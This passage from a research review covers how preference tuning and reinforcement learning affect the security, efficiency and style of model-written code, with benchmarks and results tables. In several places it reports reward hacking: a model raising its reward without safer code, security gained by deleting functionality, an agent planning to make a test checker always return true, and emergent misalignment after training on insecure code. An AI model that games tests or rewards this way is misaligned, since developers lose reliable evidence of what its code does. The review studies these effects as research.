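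Judging whether one recorded run is safe is easier than judging whether a whole program is. Le and colleagues tested this on attacks with known outcomes from CWEval, the security benchmark with real tests. FALCON's fixed rules caught 97.4% of the violations and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the safe runs. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, caught 33.6% and raised false alarms on 18.0%. GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when it read the source code and 88% of the time when it read the record of the run. Its score on source code is far below the near-perfect security scores of older models on CodePrefBench, where a judge only had to choose between a flawed program and its repair. The comparison somewhat favours FALCON, because the benchmark supplied the right attack, and finding one is a large part of the task.

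For the training experiment, the researchers used GRPO on two Qwen2.5-Coder models. The reward was an equally weighted average of the share of tests passed and a security score. They tried six security scores. Three came from REAL, Yao and colleagues' method, which uses a static analyser; SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code; and FALCON. The other three were the averages of each pair. They trained the models on 655 tasks and measured the functional-and-secure rate on another 164, with tests that were not part of any reward. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

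| Security score in the reward | Functional and secure, 3B | Functional and secure, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

(Le and colleagues do not label the scores in the last two rows, which follow the order of their list of rewards.)

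All six models steadily increased their own reward. With REAL or SecCodePRM alone, however, the 3B model's functional-and-secure rate eventually fell while its reward kept rising, so it was evidently learning to raise its reward without making its code safer.

Averaging the security scores from REAL and SecCodePRM did not help, probably because both analyse the source code and can miss the same flaws. Suppose a vulnerable program passes its tests and both give it a security score of 1. It then earns the full reward of 1, the same as a secure program. If FALCON replaces one of them and its attack succeeds, the average security score falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.75, below that of the secure program. The remaining analyser may also detect some of the flaws that FALCON's probes do not trigger.

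The same gap between a score and actual security appeared without any training, when GPT-5.4-mini repaired its programs over five rounds using one kind of feedback at a time. With feedback from a language model judge, the share of programs that the judge rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that were both functional and secure did not change. With FALCON's feedback, the functional-and-secure share rose from 61.3% to 86.6%.

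FALCON leaves the loophole in the weighted average open. Its security score during training is 1 unless an attack succeeds, so an empty function that fails every test would still earn 0.5 overall. Le and colleagues chose this lenient rule because repeated false alarms would penalize correct code and push the model toward over-defensive programs. Such programs would fail the tests used to calculate the functional-and-secure rate, so the rates in the table already reflect these losses.

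The experiment has no model trained on tests alone, so it cannot show how much the security reward reduced correctness. The attacker also wrote its probes once, before training, so a model could learn to resist only those attacks. The reported measures do not include run time, code length or readability.

### Correctness, gas and security in smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. Users pay a fee, called gas, for the operations they run, so an inefficient contract costs them more. Nobody can correct a contract after deployment, so a vulnerability is permanent. Efficiency and security can conflict. For example, Solidity, the main language for such contracts, normally checks whether a sum has become too large to store, but a programmer can switch off this check to save gas.

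Peng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Preference-Driven Methodology for High-Quality Solidity Code Generation*, tuned a 7B Qwen model for correctness, gas and security together. Sixteen models wrote 104,640 functions, of which 12,096 passed all their tests. The resulting dataset has 6,520 preference pairs for correctness and 533 each for gas and security.

In describing how it builds these pairs, the paper gives no rule for choosing between two contracts when one uses less gas and the other is more secure. It ranks candidates by test results. A program scores higher if it passes high-scoring tests, and a test scores higher if high-scoring programs pass it. As in CodeDPO, the three sets of pairs come from separate tasks, so the model never sees a gas label and a security label for the same task.

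PrefGen, their method, is supposed to balance the properties through an extra term in the DPO loss:

$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\big(\alpha R_g+\beta R_v\big)$$

$R_g$ is the gas that the chosen contract saves compared with the rejected one, and $R_v$ is the difference in their security, where each contract counts as 1 if secure and 0 if not. Here $\beta$ is the weight of security, not the DPO parameter of the same name. $R_g$ and $R_v$ are fixed before training begins, so the extra term only adds a constant to the loss and has no gradient. If the code matches the printed formula, PrefGen is ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs. To have an effect, the term would have to be inside the logistic function, as the length penalty is in length-corrected DPO.

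The results are still useful as a test of pooling. Each figure is the estimated probability that at least one of five contracts passed its tests, used less gas than the reference, or had no high-risk vulnerability according to a static analyser:

| Training | Passes tests | Uses less gas | No serious vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| SFT | 58.3% | 19.8% | 42.7% |
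| DPO | 25.0% | 6.7% | 17.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 55.7% | 37.5% | 48.7% |
| PrefGen | 66.7% | 58.9% | 62.5% |

PrefGen, which trained on gas, security and correctness pairs at once, improved all three properties. The two DPO baselines trained on gas pairs first and security pairs second. After SFT, this sequence improved gas and security but lowered the pass rate by 2.6 points. The correctness pairs may explain most of PrefGen's gain in pass rate, since mixing correctness pairs with speed pairs also protected correctness in the Qwen study.

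The size of the gains is uncertain. In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the amount of training data. The scores with the full data were 55.7%, 37.5% and 30.5%, well below PrefGen's scores in the table, and the first two are identical to those in the "SFT, then DPO" row. Four of the five pass rates are also exact twelfths, which would be a surprising coincidence in a test on the 382 functions the researchers set aside.

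In Peng and colleagues' code example, the baseline's transfer function moves tokens and then notifies the recipient if the recipient is a contract. That call gives outside code a chance to interfere. PrefGen's version is more secure and cheaper, as the paper says, but it achieves this by leaving out the notification. A plain token transfer does not need the notification. In a contract that needed it, this would be another case of improving security by deleting functionality, like those Dai and colleagues found after security tuning. PrefGen's version also switches off the arithmetic checks, which is safe there because an earlier line confirms that the sender has enough tokens.

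### Five models tuned for function and for style

In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) examined whether preference tuning can improve both what code does and how well it is written. They tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote their own training pairs. In the pairs for function, the chosen program passed its tests and the rejected one failed. The pairs for style, broadly defined, covered instruction following, readability, complexity and efficiency, coding style, and explanation.

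Every model first went through SFT on the chosen programs, then either DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN is meant to train a model to write in one attempt what best-of-n sampling would have selected from many. It combines SFT on the best sample with an IPO loss on the best and worst samples, so part of its loss directly raises the probability of the chosen program.

These results are for the instruction-tuned versions. The style score is the average of GPT-3.5's ratings of the five qualities, each on a ten-point scale.

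| Model | HumanEval+, before | DPO | BoNBoN | Style, before | DPO | BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 50.6% | 48.2% | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 62.8% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 64.0% | 65.9% | 64.0% | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

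Llama 3 solved 7 fewer of the 164 problems after DPO and 11 fewer after BoNBoN, while its style score rose by about a fifth. CodeLlama's style score, already very low, fell by a quarter or more. The other three models' style scores hardly changed.

In both of the worst cases, the loss began during SFT, before training used any rejected programs. Llama 3's HumanEval+ score fell from 54.9% to 52.4% at that stage, and CodeLlama's style score fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Sivapiran and Uddin report that only a quarter of the models that got worse during SFT recovered fully, and they recommend stopping early when this happens. An instruction-tuned model may have little to gain from imitating programs that a similar model wrote.

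Base models had more room to improve. Llama 3's base version rose from 32.3% to 47.6% on HumanEval+, still below the instruction version before preference tuning. Relative figures can mislead when scores are very low. The study calls CodeLlama's 40% drop on HumanEval catastrophic, but the base model went from solving about 5 problems to solving 3.

Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that tuning improves style more reliably than function, and report an average style gain of 10.6% for instruction-tuned models. Their table does not support this figure as an average over all five models, because the mean change in style score is about −1% with DPO and −4% with BoNBoN. The figure is close to the average gain of about 11% among only the individual ratings that rose.

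The judge's ratings add some uncertainty. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) compared them with a human's on 200 problems. The two were within three points 85% of the time, but that is a generous margin on a ten-point scale. With a one-point margin, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38. Averaging would largely cancel out random errors, but not any consistent preference the judge had for long explanations.

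The study provides limited evidence about trade-offs because the function and style pairs formed separate datasets, so the two halves of the table probably describe different tuned models. If so, they cannot show whether the Llama 3 model that gained in style is the same one that lost correctness. DPO did have a beneficial side effect on EvalPerf, the speed benchmark, where it raised the scores of four of the five instruction-tuned models by 0.5 to 3.6 points, although no pair rewarded run time on its own. None of the benchmarks measured security, even though the paper opens with a program that stores passwords in plain text as an example of bad code.

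### Merging, multi-objective DPO and constraints

Three general techniques treat the properties separately instead of pooling them. No experiment on code-writing models discussed so far compares any of these techniques with pooling, so the case for using them in code is mostly theoretical.

The first is merging. Developers tune one copy of a model for each property and then combine the changes in their weights:

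$$\theta=\theta_0+a\,(\theta_{\text{short}}-\theta_0)+b\,(\theta_{\text{secure}}-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and the other two for the weights of the copies tuned for brevity and security. Developers can try many values of $a$ and $b$ without further training and keep the pair that does best on all their benchmarks. However, the merge also adds each copy's side effects, such as omitted input checks if the brevity copy has learned to leave them out. Liu and colleagues merged some of their CodeFavor models, but those models judge code rather than write it.

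Multi-objective DPO keeps the preference pairs for one property and adds a measured score for another. Suppose the labels concern brevity and $s(y)$ is a security score. If the aim is a weighted total of the two, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the DPO derivation gives:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_1}\Big\{\beta\big[\log\rho(x,y_w)-\log\rho(x,y_l)\big]-w_2\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]\Big\}\Big)$$

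In the upload pair, Program A is shorter ($s=0$) and Program B is secure ($s=1$). If 70% of the labels favour A, the optimum of ordinary DPO at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of A by 4,780. With equal weights for brevity and security, the optimum roughly halves those odds. By setting the weights, the developer decides how much security counts, instead of leaving that to the number of labels.

However, if the labels on a pair are unanimous, as they are in most datasets, the optimum again has no limit, whatever the security score. The score then only slows the change. At the start of training, the upload pair would pull on the model a little over a third as strongly as a pair whose shorter program is also the secure one.

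A constraint sets a limit on one property while training improves another. For example, the aim might be the fastest programs possible with at most 2% of them vulnerable. Training subtracts a penalty $\mu$ from the reward of each vulnerable program and adjusts it after every step:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(v-0.02)\big)$$

where $v$ is the current share of vulnerable programs and $\eta$ is a step size. At $v=0.05$ the penalty rises, and once $v$ is below 0.02 it falls again. Developers choose a limit they can explain, not a weight whose effect they have to guess. A gate is the strictest constraint, because it applies to every program and not to the average. SecCoderX's length rule is a fixed penalty of a similar kind. APO also adjusts a weight during training, but in response to the probability of the chosen program and not to a second property.

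A 2% limit on the training tasks does not guarantee 2% on other tasks, and the penalty works only as well as its detector. With REAL's analyser as the detector, the 3B model in the FALCON experiment might have met such a limit while its code became less secure.

### Which method addresses which cause

Combining objectives deals with only some of the mechanisms that cause side effects:

| Cause | What addresses it | What remains |
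|---|---|---|
| An unscored property accompanies the scored one | Score both on the same programs, or balance the pairs | Someone has to know which property to measure |
| Labels favour different properties | Explicit weights, multi-objective DPO, constraints | Programs that cannot have both properties still require a choice |
| Probability moves to programs in no pair | Reinforcement learning, which scores what the model actually writes, or an added SFT term, as in APO and BoNBoN | SFT ties the model to the quality of the chosen programs |
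| A few tokens decide the outcome | A loss confined to the differing tokens, as in SafeCoder and LPO | Incidental differences still count, and the code may become incoherent |
| A broken program can earn reward | A product or a gate | Both depend on the tests |
| The score misses real flaws | Attacks on the running program, as in FALCON, and better tests | Flaws that no attack or test triggers |

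Pooling separate datasets, as Peng and colleagues and CodeDPO did, does not by itself satisfy the first row. A pair of contracts ranked by gas use does not show which is more secure unless someone also checks the security of both. The easiest way to improve such a dataset would be to run every available measurement on every pair, including pairs collected for another purpose. Before training, developers could then see how often the contract that uses less gas is also the less secure one.

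The fourth row is a problem for any reward that gives a whole program one number, as most rewards in this section do. If Program A and Program B differ by six lines, a single low security score does not show which of those lines matters. Reinforcement learning can identify that line from many samples in which the check appears with different surrounding code, but only if the model sometimes writes the check. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* instead assigns rewards to individual tokens and can flag those that break the language's grammar. FALCON already records which attack succeeded and how the program responded. Its repair loop passes this information to the model, but its training reward reduces it to a 0 or a 1.

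## How reliable is the evidence, and does it hold for current models?

Most studies of code tuning did not measure side effects, so they cannot show that tuning left other qualities unchanged. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review (11%) measured a quality other than their target. Of the 124 studies that trained a model, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured another quality they were not trying to improve.

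The published results are also mostly positive. The review counts 737 tests of a technique. The technique improved its target in 561 of them, left it unchanged in 10 and made it worse in 11. The rest were mixed or did not report a direction. Researchers rarely publish negative results, so this record probably overstates the benefits.

The review is itself a preprint by a single author, Kadam, whose company, Cerby, funded the work. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, screened the records and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person checked a sample and disagreed with 14.4% of the extracted entries. If the same share of the 558 studies counted as measuring no other quality had in fact measured one, the number that did would rise from 70 to about 150, or 24% of the studies, which is still a minority. However, the second person was Kadam's colleague, and Kadam could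 not retrieve 687 of the 1,777 reports sought. Among peer-reviewed studies alone, 12% measured another quality, so the large number of preprints does not explain the result.

### A controlled test on two recent models

Kadam also tuned two versions of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and measured several properties of each. One version has 31 billion parameters, and the other has about 26 billion but uses only some of them for each token.

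All the tuning aimed to produce programs that pass their tests and raise few static-analyser warnings. SFT used passing programs without warnings. DPO used pairs of passing programs, with the one that had fewer warnings marked as chosen. Reinforcement learning with GRPO rewarded programs for passing their tests and having no warnings.

Each tuned model then wrote four programs per task. A ranker dropped those that failed the examples in the prompt and, of the rest, kept the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings. This procedure, best-of-n sampling, also improves an untuned model, so a fair comparison would set the tuned model's best of four against the untuned model's.

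| Model | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Programs with a security warning | Functional and secure (CWEval) | HumanEval+ pass@1 | Recent contests pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, untuned, one attempt | 26.5 | 44.8% | 49.5% | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| 31B, untuned, best of four | 19.2 | 35.6% | 55.4% | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| 31B, SFT | 16.7 | 32.1% | 53.7% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| 31B, DPO | 15.1 | 28.5% | 54.8% | 85.5% | 28.0% |
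| 31B, reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 27.7% | 56.2% | 88.3% | 28.1% |
| 26B, untuned, one attempt | 28.9 | 48.7% | 47.3% | 89.2% | 23.0% |
| 26B, untuned, best of four | 20.7 | 38.3% | 50.4% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| 26B, SFT | 18.1 | 30.8% | 55.8% | 88.7% | 24.0% |
| 26B, DPO | 16.7 | 29.9% | 56.4% | 90.5% | 22.9% |
| 26B, reinforcement learning | 14.0 | 28.9% | 53.2% | 92.9% | 22.8% |

With the same sampling, the tuned models' programs had 12% to 33% fewer maintainability issues than the untuned models'. The analysers may account for part of this gain, because the same tools helped to select the training examples, rank the four attempts and count the issues at the end.

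Measures that did not depend on those tools changed little. All six tuned models stayed within the margin of error of the untuned best of four on cognitive complexity and on two benchmarks that test whether programs are both functional and secure. Cognitive complexity penalises nested and interrupted control flow. The margin on CWEval is 7 to 8 points, so the test could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Kadam also reports one result for single attempts without the ranker, in which the 26B model's functional-and-secure rate on CWEval was 47.3% before tuning and 47.4% after reinforcement learning.

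The experiment also measured speed and length, which the tuning had not rewarded. For all six tuned models, changes in speed scores based on CPU instructions were within the margin of error. On two benchmarks based on run time, four of twelve comparisons favoured the tuned models and none favoured the untuned ones. On the maintainability tasks, the tuned models' programs were up to 11% longer than the best of four attempts by the untuned models, but shorter than the untuned models' single attempts. Tuning for fewer warnings therefore did not noticeably slow or bloat these models' programs.

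In a separate comparison, Kadam retrained the 31B model with each of ten published methods, including SafeCoder and SecCoderX. Seven improved every measure of their target over a single attempt by the untuned model, three did so over its best of two attempts, and none did so over a best-of-n run that averaged about four calls. The last comparison favours repeated sampling because most of the tuned models made only one call per task, but it shows how much of a reported gain a developer could get without training.

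### Why correctness fell on one benchmark and not on others

The tuned 31B models scored 7.7 to 10.6 points lower on HumanEval+ than the untuned model did in one attempt. About 2 of those points come from the sampling procedure, since the untuned model also scored lower with best-of-four sampling than in a single attempt. Tuning accounts for the other 5.7 to 8.5 points, or about 9 to 14 of the 164 tasks. On programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training, the tuned models scored within half a point of the untuned model's single attempt.

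One explanation is contamination. HumanEval dates from 2021, and its problems and solutions have had years to spread across the web, so a model may have memorised some of them. Tuning could weaken its recall of them without making it worse at new problems. The other explanation is a ceiling effect. A model that solves 96% of the tasks has almost no room to improve, so any large change in its score must be a loss. A score that high may also be partly luck, which would not carry over to the next measurement.

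A ceiling explains why no gains offset the losses, but not why a model failed 9 to 14 tasks that it could solve before. The 26B model, which started at 89%, shows no clear loss. This fits both a ceiling effect, since the model had more room to improve, and memorisation, since it may have memorised less.

Results from the recent contests cannot show which explanation is right, and they are also a weaker test for a general loss of ability than they appear. Kadam correctly argues that a loss of 8 to 11 points would have been visible there. But a general loss might instead remove a fixed proportion of the problems that a model can solve. With the same sampling, DPO lowered the 31B model's HumanEval+ score by 9% in relative terms. The same relative fall from the contest score of 29.1% would be 2.6 points, well within the margin of error of 6.3 points.

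LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems, is a better test. Kadam used problems published between February and April 2025, just after Gemma 4's training data ends. The untuned 31B model solved 74.4% of them, counting the best of four attempts, so a 9% fall would be nearly 7 points. The tuned models instead scored 3 to 5 points higher, which makes a general loss of ability unlikely.

The ceiling explanation does not apply to most of the correctness losses reported after security or speed tuning, because those models usually started far below 90%. Contamination could apply, since many of the same studies used HumanEval or MBPP, which are old and public. In Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques of all kinds on the 31B model, 58 scored below a single untuned attempt on extended versions of those two benchmarks, while 44 scored above it on LiveCodeBench. A study that used only the extended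 benchmarks could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that used only LiveCodeBench.

### How the usual measures mislead

The choice of measure matters just as much for security. Of the 29 security techniques in that comparison, 23 produced fewer warnings than best-of-n sampling on CyberSecEval, which uses a rule-based detector. Only 6 beat best-of-n sampling on CWEval, which runs the programs and measures how many are both functional and secure. These counts ignore margins of error, but the gap is wide. Broken programs may account for some of the gap, since Dai and colleagues found that models often made a program secure by deleting the risky part.

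Another reason is that detectors miss many flaws. Kadam cites *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2025), in which the analyser CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java programs. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable and a detector with the same success rate flags 9 of them. If tuning fixes only those 9, the warnings disappear but 31 programs remain vulnerable.

The published error rates for CyberSecEval's detector conflict. Its developers, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), checked a sample by hand and reported that 96% of its warnings were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure code. Jinjun Peng and colleagues (2025), who developed CWEval, later reported that the detector flagged only 562 of 1,916 supposedly vulnerable samples, or 29%. Kadam, who cites both, points out that the later check used extracted snippets and that neither team was independent. A third study cited in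 the review, by Tessa and colleagues (2026), found that static analysers overestimated the security of model-written code by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the "secure" programs did not work.

Speed measures also disagree. On EffiBench, all 22 efficiency techniques in the comparison had shorter run times than a single attempt, but only 9 improved the EvalPerf score, which counts CPU instructions. Random timing noise is unlikely to explain the EffiBench result, because it should also have made about half of the other 44 techniques seem faster, and only 2 did. Programs can run faster without using fewer instructions, for example by making better use of the processor's cache. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, which may contribute to the disagreement.

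The same figures hint that techniques for security or readability can make programs slower. If 2 of the 44 techniques made programs faster, any of the other 42 whose scores differ from the single attempt's made them slower. But best-of-n sampling, which selects for few warnings, did worse than a single attempt on EffiBench and better on EvalPerf, so the two measures give opposite results on whether selecting clean code makes programs slower.

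Small speed gains are harder to distinguish from noise. If run time varies by 12% between runs, as in the WEDGE study, a single timing cannot reliably detect a 6% improvement, the largest that Gee and colleagues reported. Averaging 50 independent runs would reduce the variation to about 1.7%. But repetition does not help if the tests give programs too little work for a speed difference to show. Nhat Minh Le and colleagues (2026) ran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks 30 times each. With the benchmarks' own tests, only 6.11% of the solutions presented as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions. Feng and colleagues used two of these benchmarks, EvalPerf and Mercury, to compare speed pairs with correctness pairs.

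Many researchers use a language model to judge readability. Kadam cites a test by Ouédraogo and colleagues (2025) in which such ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, so the Python scores were almost unrelated to what people find readable. An older statistical model of readability did better on Java, at 0.31.

Kadam's own judge, Claude Opus 5.5 with detailed instructions and a correction for length, agreed much better with people. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the author's ratings and 0.67 with those of three other engineers, though all of them worked at the same company. Judges evidently vary too much to assume that one is reliable because another agreed with people. A study that uses a judge to report better style therefore needs its own comparison with human ratings.

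Even measured correctness depends on how thorough the tests are. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval, and its developers, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), report that the extra tests lowered pass rates by as much as 19% to 29%. Preference pairs built with weak tests will contain chosen programs that do not work, and an evaluation with weak tests will not detect the consequences.

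### What current models write

Most of the tuning experiments described so far used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, such as CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Today's leading models write working code far more often, so the effects may not be the same size in them. The Gemma 4 test is more recent, but Gemma 4 is also well behind the leading models.

Kadam compared thirteen current models without tuning them, and the table shows eight of them. All the figures come from single attempts. In the last two columns, each model worked as an agent, meaning it could read files, edit them and run commands in a real codebase.

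| Model | Recent contests pass@1 | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Functional and secure (CWEval) | Speed score (EvalPerf) | SusVibes: works | SusVibes: secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 74.9% | 78.1 | 94.6% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 73.7% | 80.4 | 91.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.8% | 22.6 | 72.8% | 76.3 | 90.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56.6% | 24.1 | 66.4% | 75.8 | 84.8% | 40.4% |
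| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 24.3 | 69.4% | 78.2 | 84.4% | 42.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 58.4% | 76.9 | 66.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 49.5% | 78.1 | 32.6% | 5.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 45.0% | 79.4 | 29.6% | 4.9% |

Models that solved more contest problems also wrote cleaner and safer code. Across the thirteen models, the contest score had a correlation of −0.96 with the number of maintainability issues and 0.95 with the functional-and-secure rate on CWEval. Its correlation with the code's speed was only 0.22. Despite the near-perfect correlation for maintainability, issue rates varied much less than contest scores. The best contest score was more than three times the worst, but the cleanest model still had 72% as many issues per line as the model with the most. The CWEval rate counts only programs that are both functional and secure, so it rises partly because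 stronger models write more programs that work.

The problem is larger in real codebases. In SusVibes, the benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to add a feature that a human developer once implemented with a vulnerability and later patched. The request describes the feature but does not mention the security risk. Separate tests check whether the feature works and whether it is secure.

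Models now write more secure code, but many of their working solutions are still vulnerable. In Kadam's comparison, the ten strongest models had pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. The gap is nearly the same for MiniMax M3 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. But if every solution that counts as secure also works, 60% of Claude Opus 5.5's working solutions are secure, compared with 41% of MiniMax M3's.

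SusVibes exaggerates the danger of ordinary tasks because it includes only features that a person had already implemented insecurely. A newer benchmark by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), cited by Kadam and also built from real vulnerabilities, is harder. The best of six leading agents wrote code that was both functional and secure for only 25.1% of its 450 tasks.

For bloat, the most relevant benchmark is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs as new requirements arrive. It measures verbosity (the share of redundant code) and structural erosion (the concentration of complexity in a few places). In the original study, the best agent passed 14.8% of 196 checkpoints, and no agent completed any of the 36 problems. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs. Kadam reports that the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473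 open-source Python projects, although those projects were written for different problems.

Asking the agents for better quality made their first versions cleaner, but the code then degraded just as quickly. Most tuning studies examine only one finished function, so they would miss this kind of decline. Stronger models did better here too. When Kadam ran the benchmark on the thirteen models, erosion ranged from 0.33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.57 for the weakest models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

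Evidence from real projects is more mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and compared them with projects that did not adopt it. Development sped up considerably but only for a while, whereas analyser warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher.

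A second analysis in the same study accounted for the size of the codebase and the pace of development. After this adjustment, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which rose mainly because there was more code. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor, so the larger amount of code explains only part of the apparent decline in quality.

### Why this does not identify preference tuning as the cause

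SusVibes and SlopCodeBench test finished models and do not compare the same model with and without preference tuning, so they cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of pretraining. The correlation across thirteen models cannot separate them either, because stronger models differ from weaker ones in size, data and every stage of training.

Insecure code was already common before preference tuning became standard for code models. Kadam cites Pearce and colleagues (2022), who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by an early version of GitHub Copilot. That version used Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained mainly to continue public code. Today's vulnerabilities could therefore be left over from pretraining, and preference tuning may have reduced them, increased them or had no effect.

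The Cursor study is even less direct evidence about preference tuning. Developers decided which suggestions to accept, and Cursor offers models from several companies. A project's code could become more complex because of the model, the editor or how its developers used them.

Developers' accounts of their training give only some of the information needed to tell whether the evidence holds for current models. Qwen's description of Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, lists the training signals but not what each one changed. Kadam's comparison does not report what code preference data any of its thirteen models received, and for seven of them the developers had not stated when the training data ended.

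The closest evidence from a leading model concerns rewards for passing tests. Kadam cites Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), who observed an agent planning to bypass its tests during reinforcement learning by making the checking function always return "true". Because this happened during training, the reward is a plausible cause. The example shows that a model can learn to exploit a test, but not how such training affects the security or length of code that solves the task without exploiting the tests.

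Researchers have shown a causal link in a more extreme case, where the training code was deliberately insecure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on answers containing vulnerable code. The models then gave toxic or otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, most often GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Secure code did not have this effect, nor did insecure code presented as educational. Later work has reproduced the effect with other harmful data, including bad medical advice, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Minder and colleagues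 (2026) object that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data. Preference datasets that contain insecure code by accident are even less like Betley's setup, because the vulnerable programs are usually scattered among sound ones and may be labelled as preferred for being short or fast rather than for being insecure. These experiments therefore show that training on insecure code can change unrelated behaviour, but not that a few overlooked flaws in a preference dataset would do so.
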